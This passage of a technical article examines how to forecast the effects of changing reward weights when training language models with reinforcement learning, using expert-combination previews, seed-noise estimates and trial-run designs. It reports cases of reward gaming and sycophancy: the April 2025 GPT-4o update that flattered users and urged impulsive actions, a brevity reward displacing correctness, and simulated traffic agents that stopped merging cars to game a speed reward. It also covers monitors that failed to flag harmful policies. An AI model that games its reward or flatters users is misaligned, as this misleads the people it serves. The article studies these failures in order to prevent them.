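These forecasts are good, and chance variation in the sampled answers could account for much of the 1.3-point error. But a developer usually wants to know the difference between two weightings, and the errors in the two forecasts can add up. In the worst case, the predicted difference could be off by 2.6 points and 30 tokens, which is too much for planning a small adjustment.

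The tool-calling test used Qwen3-1.7B, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a reward of 1 for keeping thinking to 168 words or fewer. Hamidieh and colleagues kept the correctness weight at 1 and trained models with the short-thinking weight set to 0.25, 1, 2.263 and 4. At the lowest weight, the trained model and the preview produced thinking of similar length. At the higher weights, both produced much shorter thinking and similarly correct tool calls. At the two highest weights, the preview's thinking was shorter than the trained model's.

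### A second training run as the yardstick

Training runs that differ only in their random seed produce different models, so a forecast error is hard to interpret without knowing how much those models differ.

The main score often varies only modestly across repeated runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports that the accuracy of coding models over three seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points or less at 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), the average scores of three nearly identical runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent differed by about 1.6 points on tasks like those in training and 2.0 on others. Much of the variation on individual benchmarks came from the evaluation itself.

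Some behavior can vary enough between seeds to hide the effect of a reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares an accuracy reward with a faithfulness reward, using three seeds for each. On one behavioral measure, the accuracy runs scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. Someone who ran one seed of each could have concluded that the faithfulness reward raised this measure, lowered it or made no difference.

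A forecast can do better than match a second run. If runs scatter randomly around an average, a perfect forecast of that average would typically be about 30% closer to any one run than another run would be. On two of the three mathematics mixtures, PoEM's probabilities were closer to the trained model's than a second run's were.

Hamidieh and colleagues made the same comparison on a larger set of rewards. They trained 20 experts on simple measures of text, such as vocabulary diversity, formality and readability, once with GRPO and once with direct preference optimization (DPO). They then trained models on 32 mixtures, each combining 2 to 16 of these measures. They also trained experts with PPO on learned reward models.

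The table gives the median reward error, which is the difference between the preview's reward and the trained model's reward, divided by the reward gained in training. If training raises the reward from 2 to 4 and the preview scores 3.6, the error is 0.2. The last column counts the mixtures for which the preview was closer to the trained model in KL divergence than the reference model was.

| Experts | PoEM, planned weights | PoEM, fitted weights | Highest-weighted expert alone | Second training run | Closer than reference |
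|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, text measures | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 32 of 32 |
| DPO, text measures | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 13 of 32 |
| PPO, four reward models | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.13 | not run | 8 of 8 |
| PPO, helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.07 | not run | 3 of 3 |

The second GRPO runs covered only nine of the 32 mixtures. On those nine, the PoEM preview with the planned weights did nearly as well on total reward as training again. Its median error was the same as the second run's, although the second run was closer on six mixtures.

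A poor approximation can still score well on total reward, though. With GRPO experts, using the highest-weighted expert alone did almost as well as combining them all, partly because some mixtures put more than 80% of the weight on one measure. KL divergence is more informative because it compares the combined model's probabilities with the trained model's along the trained model's responses. For GRPO experts, the combined model's median divergence from the trained model was 24% of the reference model's.

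It was 105% for DPO experts. Their combination earned about the right reward, but its word choices were typically no closer to the trained model's than the reference model's were. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest this is because DPO trained on a fixed set of responses, while GRPO trains on responses the current policy generates. A developer who plans a GRPO run should therefore train the experts with GRPO too, even if DPO is cheaper.

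Knowing the planned weights didn't consistently help. They gave a lower error than fitted weights with GRPO experts but a higher one with the helpfulness and harmlessness experts, although that comparison covers only three mixtures. Fitted weights may sometimes do better because they account for what each expert learned, which can differ from what its reward was meant to encourage.

Hamidieh and colleagues also retrained six of the GRPO mixtures with GDPO. The gain in total reward differed from the original run's by 0.09, no more than it typically did when they changed only the seed. They had standardized the text measures beforehand, so GDPO had little imbalance left to correct. Switching to GDPO could have a much larger effect in a project whose rewards have unequal scales.

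### When training discards the reward's scale

The adding rule assumes that a reward's size determines how far training moves the model. GRPO discards that size when it divides by the spread of the rewards, and DPO discards it by using only which of two responses scored higher. With either method, a model trained on a mixture of rewards moves about as far from the reference model as any single expert does.

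Taking a weighted average of the experts' log-ratios shrinks the predicted change, because unrelated changes partly cancel. If n experts have uncorrelated log-ratios of equal size, their even average is smaller by a factor of √n, so the average of four experts is half the size. A preview that didn't correct for this would predict too small a change, and the error would grow as the developer added components.

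Hamidieh and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the combined log-ratio by a strength factor γ, computed from the experts alone. For two experts with log-ratios of equal size, equal weights and a correlation of c, it is

γ = √(2 / (1 + c))

This factor is 1.41 if the log-ratios are uncorrelated and 1 if they are identical. In three examples, which mixed two, four and eight text measures, the factors were 1.29, 1.63 and 2.00 respectively. With the factor applied, typical previews of the text mixtures recovered 0.83 to 1.00 of the trained model's reward gain. The PPO runs kept the reward's scale, and their previews recovered 0.78 to 1.08 of the gain without the factor.

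*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that multiplying a single model's log-ratio by γ gives the optimum for a KL coefficient of β/γ. A developer can therefore use one trained model to preview the effect of changing β or of scaling every reward by the same factor.

They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. Starting from a model trained with β = 0.1, they simulated values from 0.2 down to 0.01 and retrained a model at each value for comparison. A judge model compared the results on 1,000 posts, and the simulated and retrained models generally agreed well, even at the lowest β. But with a 7-billion-parameter chat model, a factor as large as 10 began to garble the text.

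One overall factor can't correct for components with different spreads. Suppose each expert trained with GRPO on its own reward. Expert k then optimized r_k/σ_k, where σ_k is that component's spread within a prompt. An ordinary GRPO run on the weighted sum optimizes the sum divided by its own spread, σ_R. Matching the two gives a coefficient for expert k of

w_k · σ_k / σ_R

In the earlier four-response example of tool calling, correctness had a spread of 2.24, format 0.5 and the total reward 1.80. With both weights at 1, the correctness expert should get a coefficient of 1.24 and the format expert 0.28. For a GDPO run, the two coefficients should be equal. These coefficients are approximate because the spreads aren't constant. The text measures had already been standardized, so the tests on them give little evidence about this conversion.

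The right strength is also uncertain in practice. The mathematics and tool-calling runs did not divide by the spread, so in theory both needed a factor of 1. Yet the mathematics previews used the strength factor and matched well. In tool calling, a factor of 1 recovered the full reward gain at the three higher weights. Rescaling the combination as in the mathematics test brought its probabilities closer to the trained model's than either expert's were at every weight. Those runs lasted only 100 steps with a β of 0.01, which is probably too short to reach the theory's optimum. A forecaster should therefore generate previews at two or three strengths and treat the range as part of the uncertainty.

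### Rewards that no mixture of the old ones can match

If a developer adds a new component or replaces a judge, the new reward may not be a weighted sum of the old ones. The adding rule can still work if some mixture of the experts can reproduce how the new reward changes the model.

Hamidieh and colleagues found some support for this when they measured effective rank for the 20 GRPO experts. Effective rank counts how many independent directions a set of data varies in. It would be 2 if two directions had equal variance and about 1.4 if one of them had 90% of it. The experts' parameter changes were nearly unrelated, but their log-ratios varied in only about half as many effective directions as their rewards did. Different rewards may often strengthen the same few behaviors of the reference model.

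In another test, each of ten experts trained on different reward models was held out in turn. The log-ratios of the other nine explained a median of 88% of the variation in the held-out expert's log-ratio, while the other nine rewards explained only 50% of the variation in its reward.

The 88% figure overstates how predictable a new run is, because that regression used the held-out expert. A forecaster has only the new reward and must infer from it how training would change the model. When Hamidieh and colleagues made that inference for the same ten rewards, the previews recovered a median of 56% of the reward gain. Choosing the best of 16 responses from the reference model did slightly better, at 60%, but that method has to score every response with the new reward. Their image-generation tests have the same limitation as the 88% figure, because the weights came from the held-out model's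 own outputs.

They tested 50 held-out rewards in all. The coverage score was useful for deciding which previews to trust. For the text measures, they counted a reward as covered if its score was above 0.3. The scores for the ten reward models were all lower, so they split those rewards at the median of a modified score.

| Experts | Gain recovered, covered | Closer than reference, covered | Gain recovered, not covered | Closer than reference, not covered |
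|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, text measures | 0.55 | 9 of 9 | 0.22 | 5 of 11 |
| DPO, text measures | 0.69 | 3 of 9 | 0.29 | 0 of 11 |
| PPO, ten reward models | 0.60 | 4 of 5 | 0.43 | 3 of 5 |

Hamidieh and colleagues count a prediction as a failure if it recovers less than half of the gain and ends no closer to the trained model than the reference model is. By that definition, 3 of the 23 covered predictions failed, compared with 15 of the other 27. This standard is lenient, since a preview passes if either the reward or the probabilities are roughly right. They took the threshold of 0.3 from an earlier test of the same experts, so it may work less well on a new set.

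A low coverage score doesn't always mean the preview will fail. With the four reward models from the earlier table, coverage was below 0.12 for every held-out reward, yet the previews recovered 56% to 83% of the gain. This is probably because those reward models largely agree. The score is therefore better for ranking candidate rewards against one set of experts than for comparing different sets.

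Increasing the strength γ didn't make up for low coverage. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 increased the median recovery from 0.18 to 0.64 for covered GRPO rewards, but the median for the others reached only 0.26. Those rewards need a new expert, and Hamidieh and colleagues suggest training the next one on the reward with the lowest coverage.

The preview worked best when the experts' rewards were closely related to the target reward. One preview combined five experts trained on smaller reward models to predict the result of training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same family. It recovered the full reward gain, and on 325 of 347 prompts it was closer to the trained model than a second training run was. A preview using nine experts trained on other groups' reward models recovered only 60% of the gain. This was a single target, but replacing a small reward model with a larger version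 is a common change, and experts trained on the small one may already exist.

### Combining one token at a time

The adding rule applies to whole responses. Computing it exactly would require summing over every possible response, so PoEM and multi-objective decoding combine probabilities one token at a time. The result differs from the exact distribution because each token's combined probability doesn't reflect whether the experts will disagree later in the response.

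Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, give a small example. Two equally weighted experts both start a response with A 3/8 of the time and with B 5/8 of the time. After A, both choose evenly between two continuations. After B, each gives 90% to a different continuation. Combining one token at a time starts with B 5/8 of the time, since the experts agree on the first token. Over whole responses, the disagreement after B reduces its weight by a factor of

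2 · √(0.9 · 0.1) = 0.6

The weight of B falls to 5/8 · 0.6, or 3/8, so A and B should be equally likely.

Kurennoy and colleagues correct for this by generating several responses and favoring those on which the experts disagreed less during generation. They tested the correction on grade-school mathematics, combining an accuracy expert and a brevity expert that were both based on a small Gemma 4 model. With 17 responses per problem, it raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 points and shortened answers by 16 to 42 tokens. These changes are about as large as PoEM's errors on mathematics, or larger, so the approximation can matter when a forecast has to be precise.

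But the correction moves the preview toward the theoretical optimum, which real training may not reach. Hamidieh and colleagues tested three mixtures of text measures at two strengths each. Correcting the preview changed its reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations, and in all six cases it moved the probabilities further from the trained model's. The correction is probably not worth making, at least for short responses. It may be impractical for long ones, because the number of responses needed can grow exponentially with response length, as Kurennoy and colleagues show.

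### Where the preview could mislead

Without a KL penalty, an expert's probabilities may no longer show how it would rank the answers it doesn't choose. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with four answers:

| Answer | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Expert 1 always answers A and expert 2 always answers B if they are trained to the optimum without a KL penalty. They would do the same if C and D swapped scores, so no method of combining them can reveal which compromise is better. With the penalty, both experts would make D more likely relative to C, and the combination would favor D. A short run without the penalty may still preserve some of this information, but the formula no longer guarantees it.

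Imperfect experts also cause errors. Shi and colleagues prove that if each expert's log-probabilities are within L of the ideal ones, and the KL divergence from the reference model to each expert (actual or ideal) is at most C, the combined model falls short of the best achievable objective by at most 2 · exp(C) · L. The factor 2 · exp(C) is about 5.4 when C is 1 and about 300 when C is 5, so the guarantee weakens quickly for experts that have moved far from the reference model, as they often do in long runs.

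PoEM's evidence comes from small models and short training. Most of the tests used a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The GRPO experts for the text measures trained for 28 steps, and their evaluation used 30 prompts with responses of at most 96 tokens. Nobody has shown that the method works for a large model after weeks of training. Each preview also requires running the reference model and every expert for each token, although experts stored as small adapters can share most of their memory.

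Like parameter averaging, combining probabilities can't show problems that arise only when a model trains on several rewards together. Hamidieh and colleagues encountered one in tool calling, where an expert trained on the format reward alone learned the format, but a model trained on correctness plus format for 100 steps did not. A preview would probably have predicted good formatting for the second model. The researchers left those runs out of the comparison, so the published errors don't include this kind of failure, which a developer would particularly want to know about.

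*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* suggests that this gap can be large. Its method trains a separate part of the model for each reward, plus one that represents failures, and combines their outputs. On difficult science questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained this way used the right format 81% of the time, compared with 26% after training on the combined rewards with GDPO. The training differed in other ways, but a forecast based on separately trained policies could overestimate how well a joint run will do.

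The preview can also miss rare exploits of a new reward. Suppose it gives one type of response a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the new reward scores that type 1 point higher than the fitted weights predict. With β at 0.1, the true optimum would give that type a probability of about 96%. A calibration set of 1,292 responses, the size used for the text measures, would have about a 27% chance of containing no example, and its coverage score could be high even then.

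Hamidieh and colleagues consider PoEM most valuable for previewing effects that the reward doesn't measure, but they did not test whether it predicts unintended effects. A developer can at least read the combined model's responses and count anything of interest, such as refusals or mentions of goblins, before paying for a training run.

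## Trial runs and side effects

Before starting a full training run, a developer can test a forecast on several shorter or smaller runs. Unlike previews built from separate experts, these trial runs train on all the rewards together, so they can show an easy reward displacing a hard one. They also give the developer a first look at side effects, which are changes in behavior that no reward component measures.

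### Writing the forecast down

Suppose a developer plans to raise the weight on a length reward from 1 to 2. The forecast should give the expected change in average length and in accuracy, with a range for each. It should state the number of training steps and the normalization method it assumes. It should also name the benchmarks and say how their scores are averaged, because that choice can determine the result.

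In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared methods of selecting and weighting training data for GRPO. They ranked nine versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by two different averages. One average covered five mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, while the other gave equal weight to mathematics, logic and science. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33, so methods that did best on one average tended to do worse on the other. Averages that included all 12 benchmarks largely agreed. Someone who picks the average after seeing the results has a good chance of finding one that supports the forecast.

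It also helps to write down a simple baseline forecast, such as no change. If the developer predicts a 3-point loss of accuracy and the model loses 1 point, the no-change forecast was closer.

### How many seeds a trial needs

The main *DataFlex-RL* experiment trained 13 configurations of the 7-billion-parameter base model with 12 random seeds each. Ordinary GRPO raised the average score by 7.76 points, but none of the eight selection or reweighting methods clearly improved on it. One selection method led after three seeds, but its average had dropped below the baseline after 12.

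These runs varied the data policy rather than the reward weights, but they give a rough idea of the noise a developer should expect. The published confidence intervals imply that the difference between two methods trained with the same seed typically had a standard deviation of about 1.33 points. With unrelated seeds it would have been about 1.4, so matching the seeds barely reduced the noise.

The 95% interval around an average difference is

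± t · s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of seeds, and t is a standard multiplier that is large when n is small. With s at 1.33, this gives:

| Seeds per setting | Uncertainty in the difference, in points |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±3.3 |
| 5 | ±1.7 |
| 12 | ±0.8 |

A comparison with three seeds can therefore confirm a large effect but not a change of a point or two. Noise levels differ between behaviors, so the developer should calculate s separately for each one.

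A developer testing new weights should rerun the current ones alongside them, because old results make a poor baseline. Liang, Chen and colleagues ran two groups of 12 baseline runs that both drew equally on mathematics, logic and science. One group averaged 49.77 and the other, from a separate batch of experiments, averaged 49.00. That 0.77 gap is larger than the 0.61 gain from the best adaptive data mixture they tested.

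The evaluation code needs a test too. The team's early Llama results were several points too low because the evaluator silently scored unsupported mathematics tasks as zero. They now check answer parsing on a reference model before each batch of runs.

### A design with 15 runs

Spreading the runs over several weights usually gives more information than repeating the same two. For the planned change from 1 to 2, a small design could be:

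| Purpose | Length weight | Seeds per weight | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the curve | 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Check the curve | 1.4 | 3 | 3 |

The developer would proceed as follows:

1. Write down a forecast for all five weights, then train the first 12 runs.
2. Plot each outcome against the logarithm of the weight, so that every doubling covers the same distance.
3. Fit a straight line. Add a curve only if the line misses the averages by more than the differences between seeds can explain.
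4. Use the fit to predict the results at 1.4 and record the prediction before training the last three runs.

If the outcome follows a straight line on this plot, the first 12 runs measure the effect of one doubling to within about ±0.5 points at the noise level above. Splitting the same 12 runs between weights of 1 and 2 would measure it only to within ±1.2 points. The drawback of the wider range is that a weight of 4 may push the model into different behavior that is of little use for predicting the effect of a weight of 2.

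The check at 1.4 is much less precise. Seed noise alone could produce a gap of about 1.4 points between the prediction and the average of three runs, so this check can detect only serious failures. It is most useful for finding a sudden switch in behavior. The straight line predicts results halfway between those at 1 and 2, while a switch would make each run resemble the results at either 1 or 2. The developer should look at the individual runs as well as their average, because two very different behaviors can average out to exactly the predicted value.

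### Fitting a surface to several weights

With more than two components, the developer needs a surface instead of a curve. Under ordinary GRPO, multiplying every weight by the same factor changes nothing, so three components have only two ratios to explore. If x and y are the logarithms of those ratios, a quadratic surface is

outcome = a + b·x + c·y + d·x² + e·y² + f·x·y

For three reward components, a quadratic in the two weight ratios has six coefficients, so the developer needs more than six weightings to find out whether it fits. Ten weightings plus two held-out ones, with two seeds each, would take 24 runs. With five components, the quadratic has four ratios and 15 coefficients, which is probably too many for a modest budget.

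Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *MoDoMoDo* to choose a mixture of training data. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text on different mixtures of five datasets, then fitted a function to predict each mixture's average score on benchmarks outside the training data. A linear function fitted poorly even when it used all the results. A quadratic did better, including on mixtures left out of the fit, presumably because it can represent datasets that help or hinder each other. Their best mixture improved accuracy on those benchmarks by an average of 5.24% compared with equal proportions.

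The evidence for the quadratic is thin. They describe about 16 mixtures for fitting it, and a quadratic in five proportions that sum to 1 has 15 independent coefficients. They used one random seed, and for the held-out test they show the best of five data splits.

Changing the data mixture is also different from changing the reward weights, which stayed fixed in these runs at 2 for accuracy and 1 for format. A mixture determines how often the model practices each task, while a reward weight can change which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher. If a model could learn every prompt separately and trained all the way to the optimum, the mixture would have no effect as long as every prompt appeared, but the reward weights would still matter. The effects of a mixture come from limited training and from parameters that tasks share, so they may well be smooth where the effects of a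 reward weight jump. *MoDoMoDo* supports the general procedure of fitting a predictive model to pilot runs, but gives no reason to expect a quadratic to suit reward weights.

Work on data mixtures suggests some refinements. *DaMo* (2025), on models that operate mobile phones, includes the number of training steps as an input, so the fitted function predicts how performance changes during training. *MixAtlas* (2026) tries mixtures on small models and fits a Gaussian process, a curve-fitting method that gives an uncertainty for each prediction. It uses the uncertainty to choose which mixtures to try next. A developer could choose reward weights for the next trial in the same way.

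### Extending a short run

Trial runs use less compute if they can stop early. Wang, Liu and colleagues reported in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (January 2026) that training often moves in nearly a straight line. At many points during training, they recorded individual parameters and the log-probabilities the model gave to the words of some fixed reasoning texts. They then fitted a straight line to each quantity over time. Across 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and several algorithms, the line typically explained more than 70% of the variation. For supervised fine-tuning of the same base model, the figure was around 40%.

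One explanation for steady drift during training is that a reward for the final answer gives very noisy feedback on each word. Over many steps, the accidental effects cancel, and the model moves toward what successful responses have in common. A proof under simplifying assumptions shows that GRPO's average update stays close to a fixed direction multiplied by √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. That factor stays between 0.5 and 2 while p is between 20% and 80%.

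They also tested whether the line predicts later training. From the parameters W at steps 0 and 300, they projected the parameters at a later step t:

W_t = W_0 + (t/300) · (W_300 − W_0)

Accuracy on AIME 2024 improved as the projection extended to about step 900, then declined. A developer could therefore train a model for 300 steps with each candidate weighting and roughly estimate its state at step 900.

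A good linear fit doesn't guarantee a good extrapolation. If a quantity grows with the square root of the number of steps, a straight line fitted to the whole run explains 96% of its variance. But a line drawn from its starting value through its value a quarter of the way into the run would predict twice the true final value.

The projected model can also outperform the one that training produces. When Wang and colleagues projected the model's output scores instead of its parameters, the result beat ordinary training by an average of 4.2%. They attribute the gain to avoiding the deterioration that occurs late in training. This helps when the goal is a stronger model, but someone using the projection as a forecast would have missed the deterioration.

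Using several rewards could further change the direction of training during a run. When a format reward reaches its maximum, for example, it stops contributing to the update, so the direction should change. The trial should therefore continue past the point where the easy rewards level off.

Li and colleagues give an example in which the early trend points the wrong way. Their mathematical model has three strategies, and brevity and correctness each earn 1 point:

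| Strategy | Correct | Brief | Average reward | Share at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 91% | 10% | 1.01 | 45% |
| Quick | 10% | 100% | 1.10 | 5% |
| Useless | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50% |

GRPO first increases the use of the careful strategy, which is already common and does much better than the useless one. The quick strategy then slowly takes over because it gets slightly more reward than the careful one. Someone who stopped the run early would report that correctness was improving.

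In one set of experiments on language models, a lower weight on the auxiliary reward delayed the collapse of correctness but did not prevent it. A short trial at a low weight could therefore end before the collapse and look safe. One precaution is to run one trial at the current weight and one at the planned weight to full length, even if all the others are short.

### From small models to large ones

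Li and colleagues also found that a weight that was safe at one model size failed at another. The earlier comparison of long and short reasoning suggests why. With a correctness weight of 1, long answers earn more reward only if they raise the success rate by more than the brevity weight. Suppose short answers are never correct and the brevity weight is 0.5. Long answers then earn more reward than short ones for a model that solves 60% of the problems with them, but less for a model that solves 40%. The model's success rate on the training problems may therefore be a better guide than its size when a developer transfers a weight.

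Researchers had already seen abrupt changes with scale in simpler systems. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood-glucose control. They wrote nine rewards that each differed from the true goal in a known way, then varied the size of the agents' networks.

In this small sample of nine rewards, wrong weights did less harm than wrong measures. Four of the rewards measured the right things but gave them the wrong relative weights. Only one of these four, which penalized lane changes too little, led to lower true performance as the networks grew, with a sharp drop at a certain size. The other five rewards measured the wrong quantity or only part of the right one, and four of them led to lower true performance.

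Tests that varied model size missed some effects. Pan and colleagues found that longer training on the Atari reward, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, first raised the true score and then lowered it.

The clearest of the abrupt changes involved cars merging onto a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones stopped the merging cars altogether, which kept the highway traffic fast. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from trends is not enough to catch such changes. Measuring early in training how well the reward agrees with the true goal wouldn't have been enough either, since reward and goal were positively correlated in most of their environments.

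Those agents were far simpler than language models. The experiments by Li and colleagues are the closest later test, but they don't establish a sharp threshold in size. A trend across model sizes can also be due to chance. In *DataFlex-RL*, a filter that keeps only prompts of medium difficulty changed the average score by −0.83 points at 1.5 billion parameters, −0.79 at 3 billion, +0.08 at 7 billion and +1.20 at 14 billion. Noise could produce differences this large, and all the sizes except 7 billion had only three seeds, so the filter may not actually help larger models more.

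A developer should therefore run trials at two or more sizes and treat conflicting results as a warning. Even if the results agree, a final check close to the intended size is worth doing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's May 2 account of the release is the best-known description of a reward change going wrong in a widely used product.

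According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback sometimes favored agreeable answers.

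Changes that are harmless separately can cause a problem together. Suppose a response that corrects the user scores 0.10 more than one that agrees, and two changes each add 0.06 to the agreeing response's score. The correction still scores 0.04 higher after either change alone, but the agreeing response scores 0.02 higher after both.

A new signal can also weaken an old one whose weight hasn't changed. If training divides the combined reward by its standard deviation, as GRPO does, then adding an uncorrelated signal with the same standard deviation as the old one cuts the old signal's effective weight by 29%. OpenAI doesn't say whether this happened.

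The checks before launch gave mixed results:

| Check | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good results, but no launch test for sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Expert testers | Some felt that its behavior was slightly off |

OpenAI released the model because of the good test results and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was not fully independent of the new reward, because it relied partly on users' ratings and immediate preferences, which the reward also encouraged. A model trained to win quick approval was therefore likely to pass. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

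By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account omits most of what a forecaster would need, including the reward weights, the normalization method, and how much the influence of the primary signal had fallen. OpenAI also reports no run that added only the new reward. Because the other changes shipped at the same time, outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the reward, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI says memory sometimes made the effects worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

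To separate such causes, a developer can train one model with all the changes, then one more for each change with only that change left out. With three changes, that takes four runs, plus the old model as a baseline. If sycophancy disappears no matter which change is left out, the combination of all three is responsible.

### Tracing the goblins

OpenAI's investigation of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came closer to isolating one reward. The Deep Feed (2026), a news site that summarized the findings, reports that by GPT-5.4, the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of traffic but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". By those figures, the word was about 78 times as common under that setting as elsewhere, so investigators had an obvious place to look.

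Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* describes how OpenAI found the reward that led its model to mention goblins and gremlins. The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained those words with responses that didn't. The covariance rule uses the same comparison, and OpenAI could have made it before training if anyone had thought to check for those words.

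OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so the remedy isn't a clean test of the cause. Some of the model's own responses also became examples for later supervised training, which reinforced the habit. A trial of reinforcement learning alone would miss this effect, so trials should include any later training stage that reuses the model's responses.

### Better reasoning, worse instruction-following

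Side effects also appear when the reward is simple and accurate. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models still follow instructions while solving mathematics problems. Each of its 420 test prompts combines a problem with one to three instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas, answering in Chinese or ending with a particular phrase.

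The fall in instruction-following described earlier for Qwen2.5-7B comes from a GRPO run that rewarded only correctness. A repeat of the training added 0.1 points for marking off the reasoning in the required way, but still gave no reward for following the user's instructions.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics accuracy | Followed every instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 13.59% | 15.95% |
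| Correctness reward | 28.39% | 10.48% |
| Correctness plus format reward | 24.80% | 14.52% |

Raising the format weight from 0 to 0.1 recovered about three quarters of the lost instruction-following but lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Perhaps practice with one formatting rule helped the model follow others. But the model followed instructions on only 61 prompts instead of 44, and the paper gives one result per setting, so chance could account for much of the difference. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the same change slightly lowered instruction-following, from 8.33% to 7.62%, so a side effect found on one starting model may not appear on another.

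Response length may be part of the cause. Fu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with different length limits, giving no reward to responses that exceeded them.

| Maximum length in training | Mathematics accuracy | Followed every instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 36.13% | 17.14% |
| 1,000 tokens | 28.73% | 19.05% |
| 2,000 tokens | 36.32% | 16.43% |
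| 4,000 tokens | 40.03% | 16.91% |
| 8,000 tokens | 39.82% | 14.29% |

Long reasoning may weaken instruction-following by putting more distance between the instruction and the answer. Consistent with this, repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning raised the share of prompts on which Qwen3-32B followed every instruction from 43.81% to 59.29%, though its accuracy fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. If so, a heavier weight on brevity could improve instruction-following even when the reward doesn't measure it, so instruction-following is worth measuring when forecasting the effects of a change in a length weight.

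### Looking for side effects before training

The covariance rule gives a way to screen many behaviors at once using sampled responses:

1. Sample several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, including kinds of prompts that the training won't use.
2. Label each response for a long list of behaviors, such as refusing, agreeing with a false claim, ignoring an instruction or expressing certainty. A judge model can do most of this, with people checking a sample.
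3. Within each prompt, calculate how each behavior varies with each reward component. Average over prompts and multiply by the planned change in the component's effective weight.
4. Rank the behaviors by the size of the predicted shift, and check the largest ones on new prompts.
5. Measure the same behaviors in the trial runs, including those with small predicted shifts.

The fresh prompts in step 4 matter because testing a long list of behaviors produces false alarms. With 200 behaviors and a 5% significance level, about ten will look significant by chance even if the reward affects none of them.

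This screening only covers behaviors on the list. To find others, people can compare responses from the trial runs with responses from control runs, ideally without knowing which is which. At OpenAI, the vague unease of some expert testers was the best warning the company had. A preview from combined expert models would give people responses to read even earlier, though Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether their preview predicts unintended effects.

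A program can also compare how often each word appears in the two models' responses. This might catch a habit like the goblins, but it requires a large sample. Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 10,000 responses and its use rises by 175%. In 100,000 responses from each model, it would appear about 10 times before the change and 27 or 28 times after. That difference has a p-value of about 0.004, so in a search of 50,000 words, chance alone could produce up to 200 results as strong. Checking the results on a second set of responses would remove most of the false ones.

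Automatic alarms based on overall differences in behavior are less dependable. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a smaller, trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a harmful policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks. A successful update would also produce a large difference from the old model.

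### Behaviors too rare to sample

If a behavior doesn't appear in n responses, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Finding no examples in 3,000 responses only shows that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Even at one response per person, a behavior that occurs in 1 in 1,000 responses would occur 500,000 times a week.

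For serious behaviors, it is better to generate examples than to wait for them to appear. The developer can have a model produce pairs of responses to the same prompt, one with the behavior and one without, as Shapira and colleagues did for sycophancy, and then score both with every reward component. If the response with the behavior scores higher by g on component k, raising that component's weight by Δ multiplies the odds of the behavior by about exp(Δ·g/β) at the KL-penalized optimum.

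If a behavior has a rate of 1 in 10,000 and a gap of 0.5, increasing the weight by 0.1 with β at 0.05 raises the rate to only about 1 in 3,700. With β at 0.005, the same increase would make the behavior appear in more than two thirds of responses. The calculation assumes that the behavior turns up during training, which may not happen in a short run, so a trial without the behavior is weak evidence that a longer run would be safe.

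Trial runs will still miss some side effects. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, introduce an optional early-testing phase for some releases, and block a launch over qualitative concerns even when the A/B results look good. A developer changing reward weights can release the new model to a small group first and keep the old one available in case it needs to be restored. The group should use the model long enough to notice problems that a quick rating doesn't capture.
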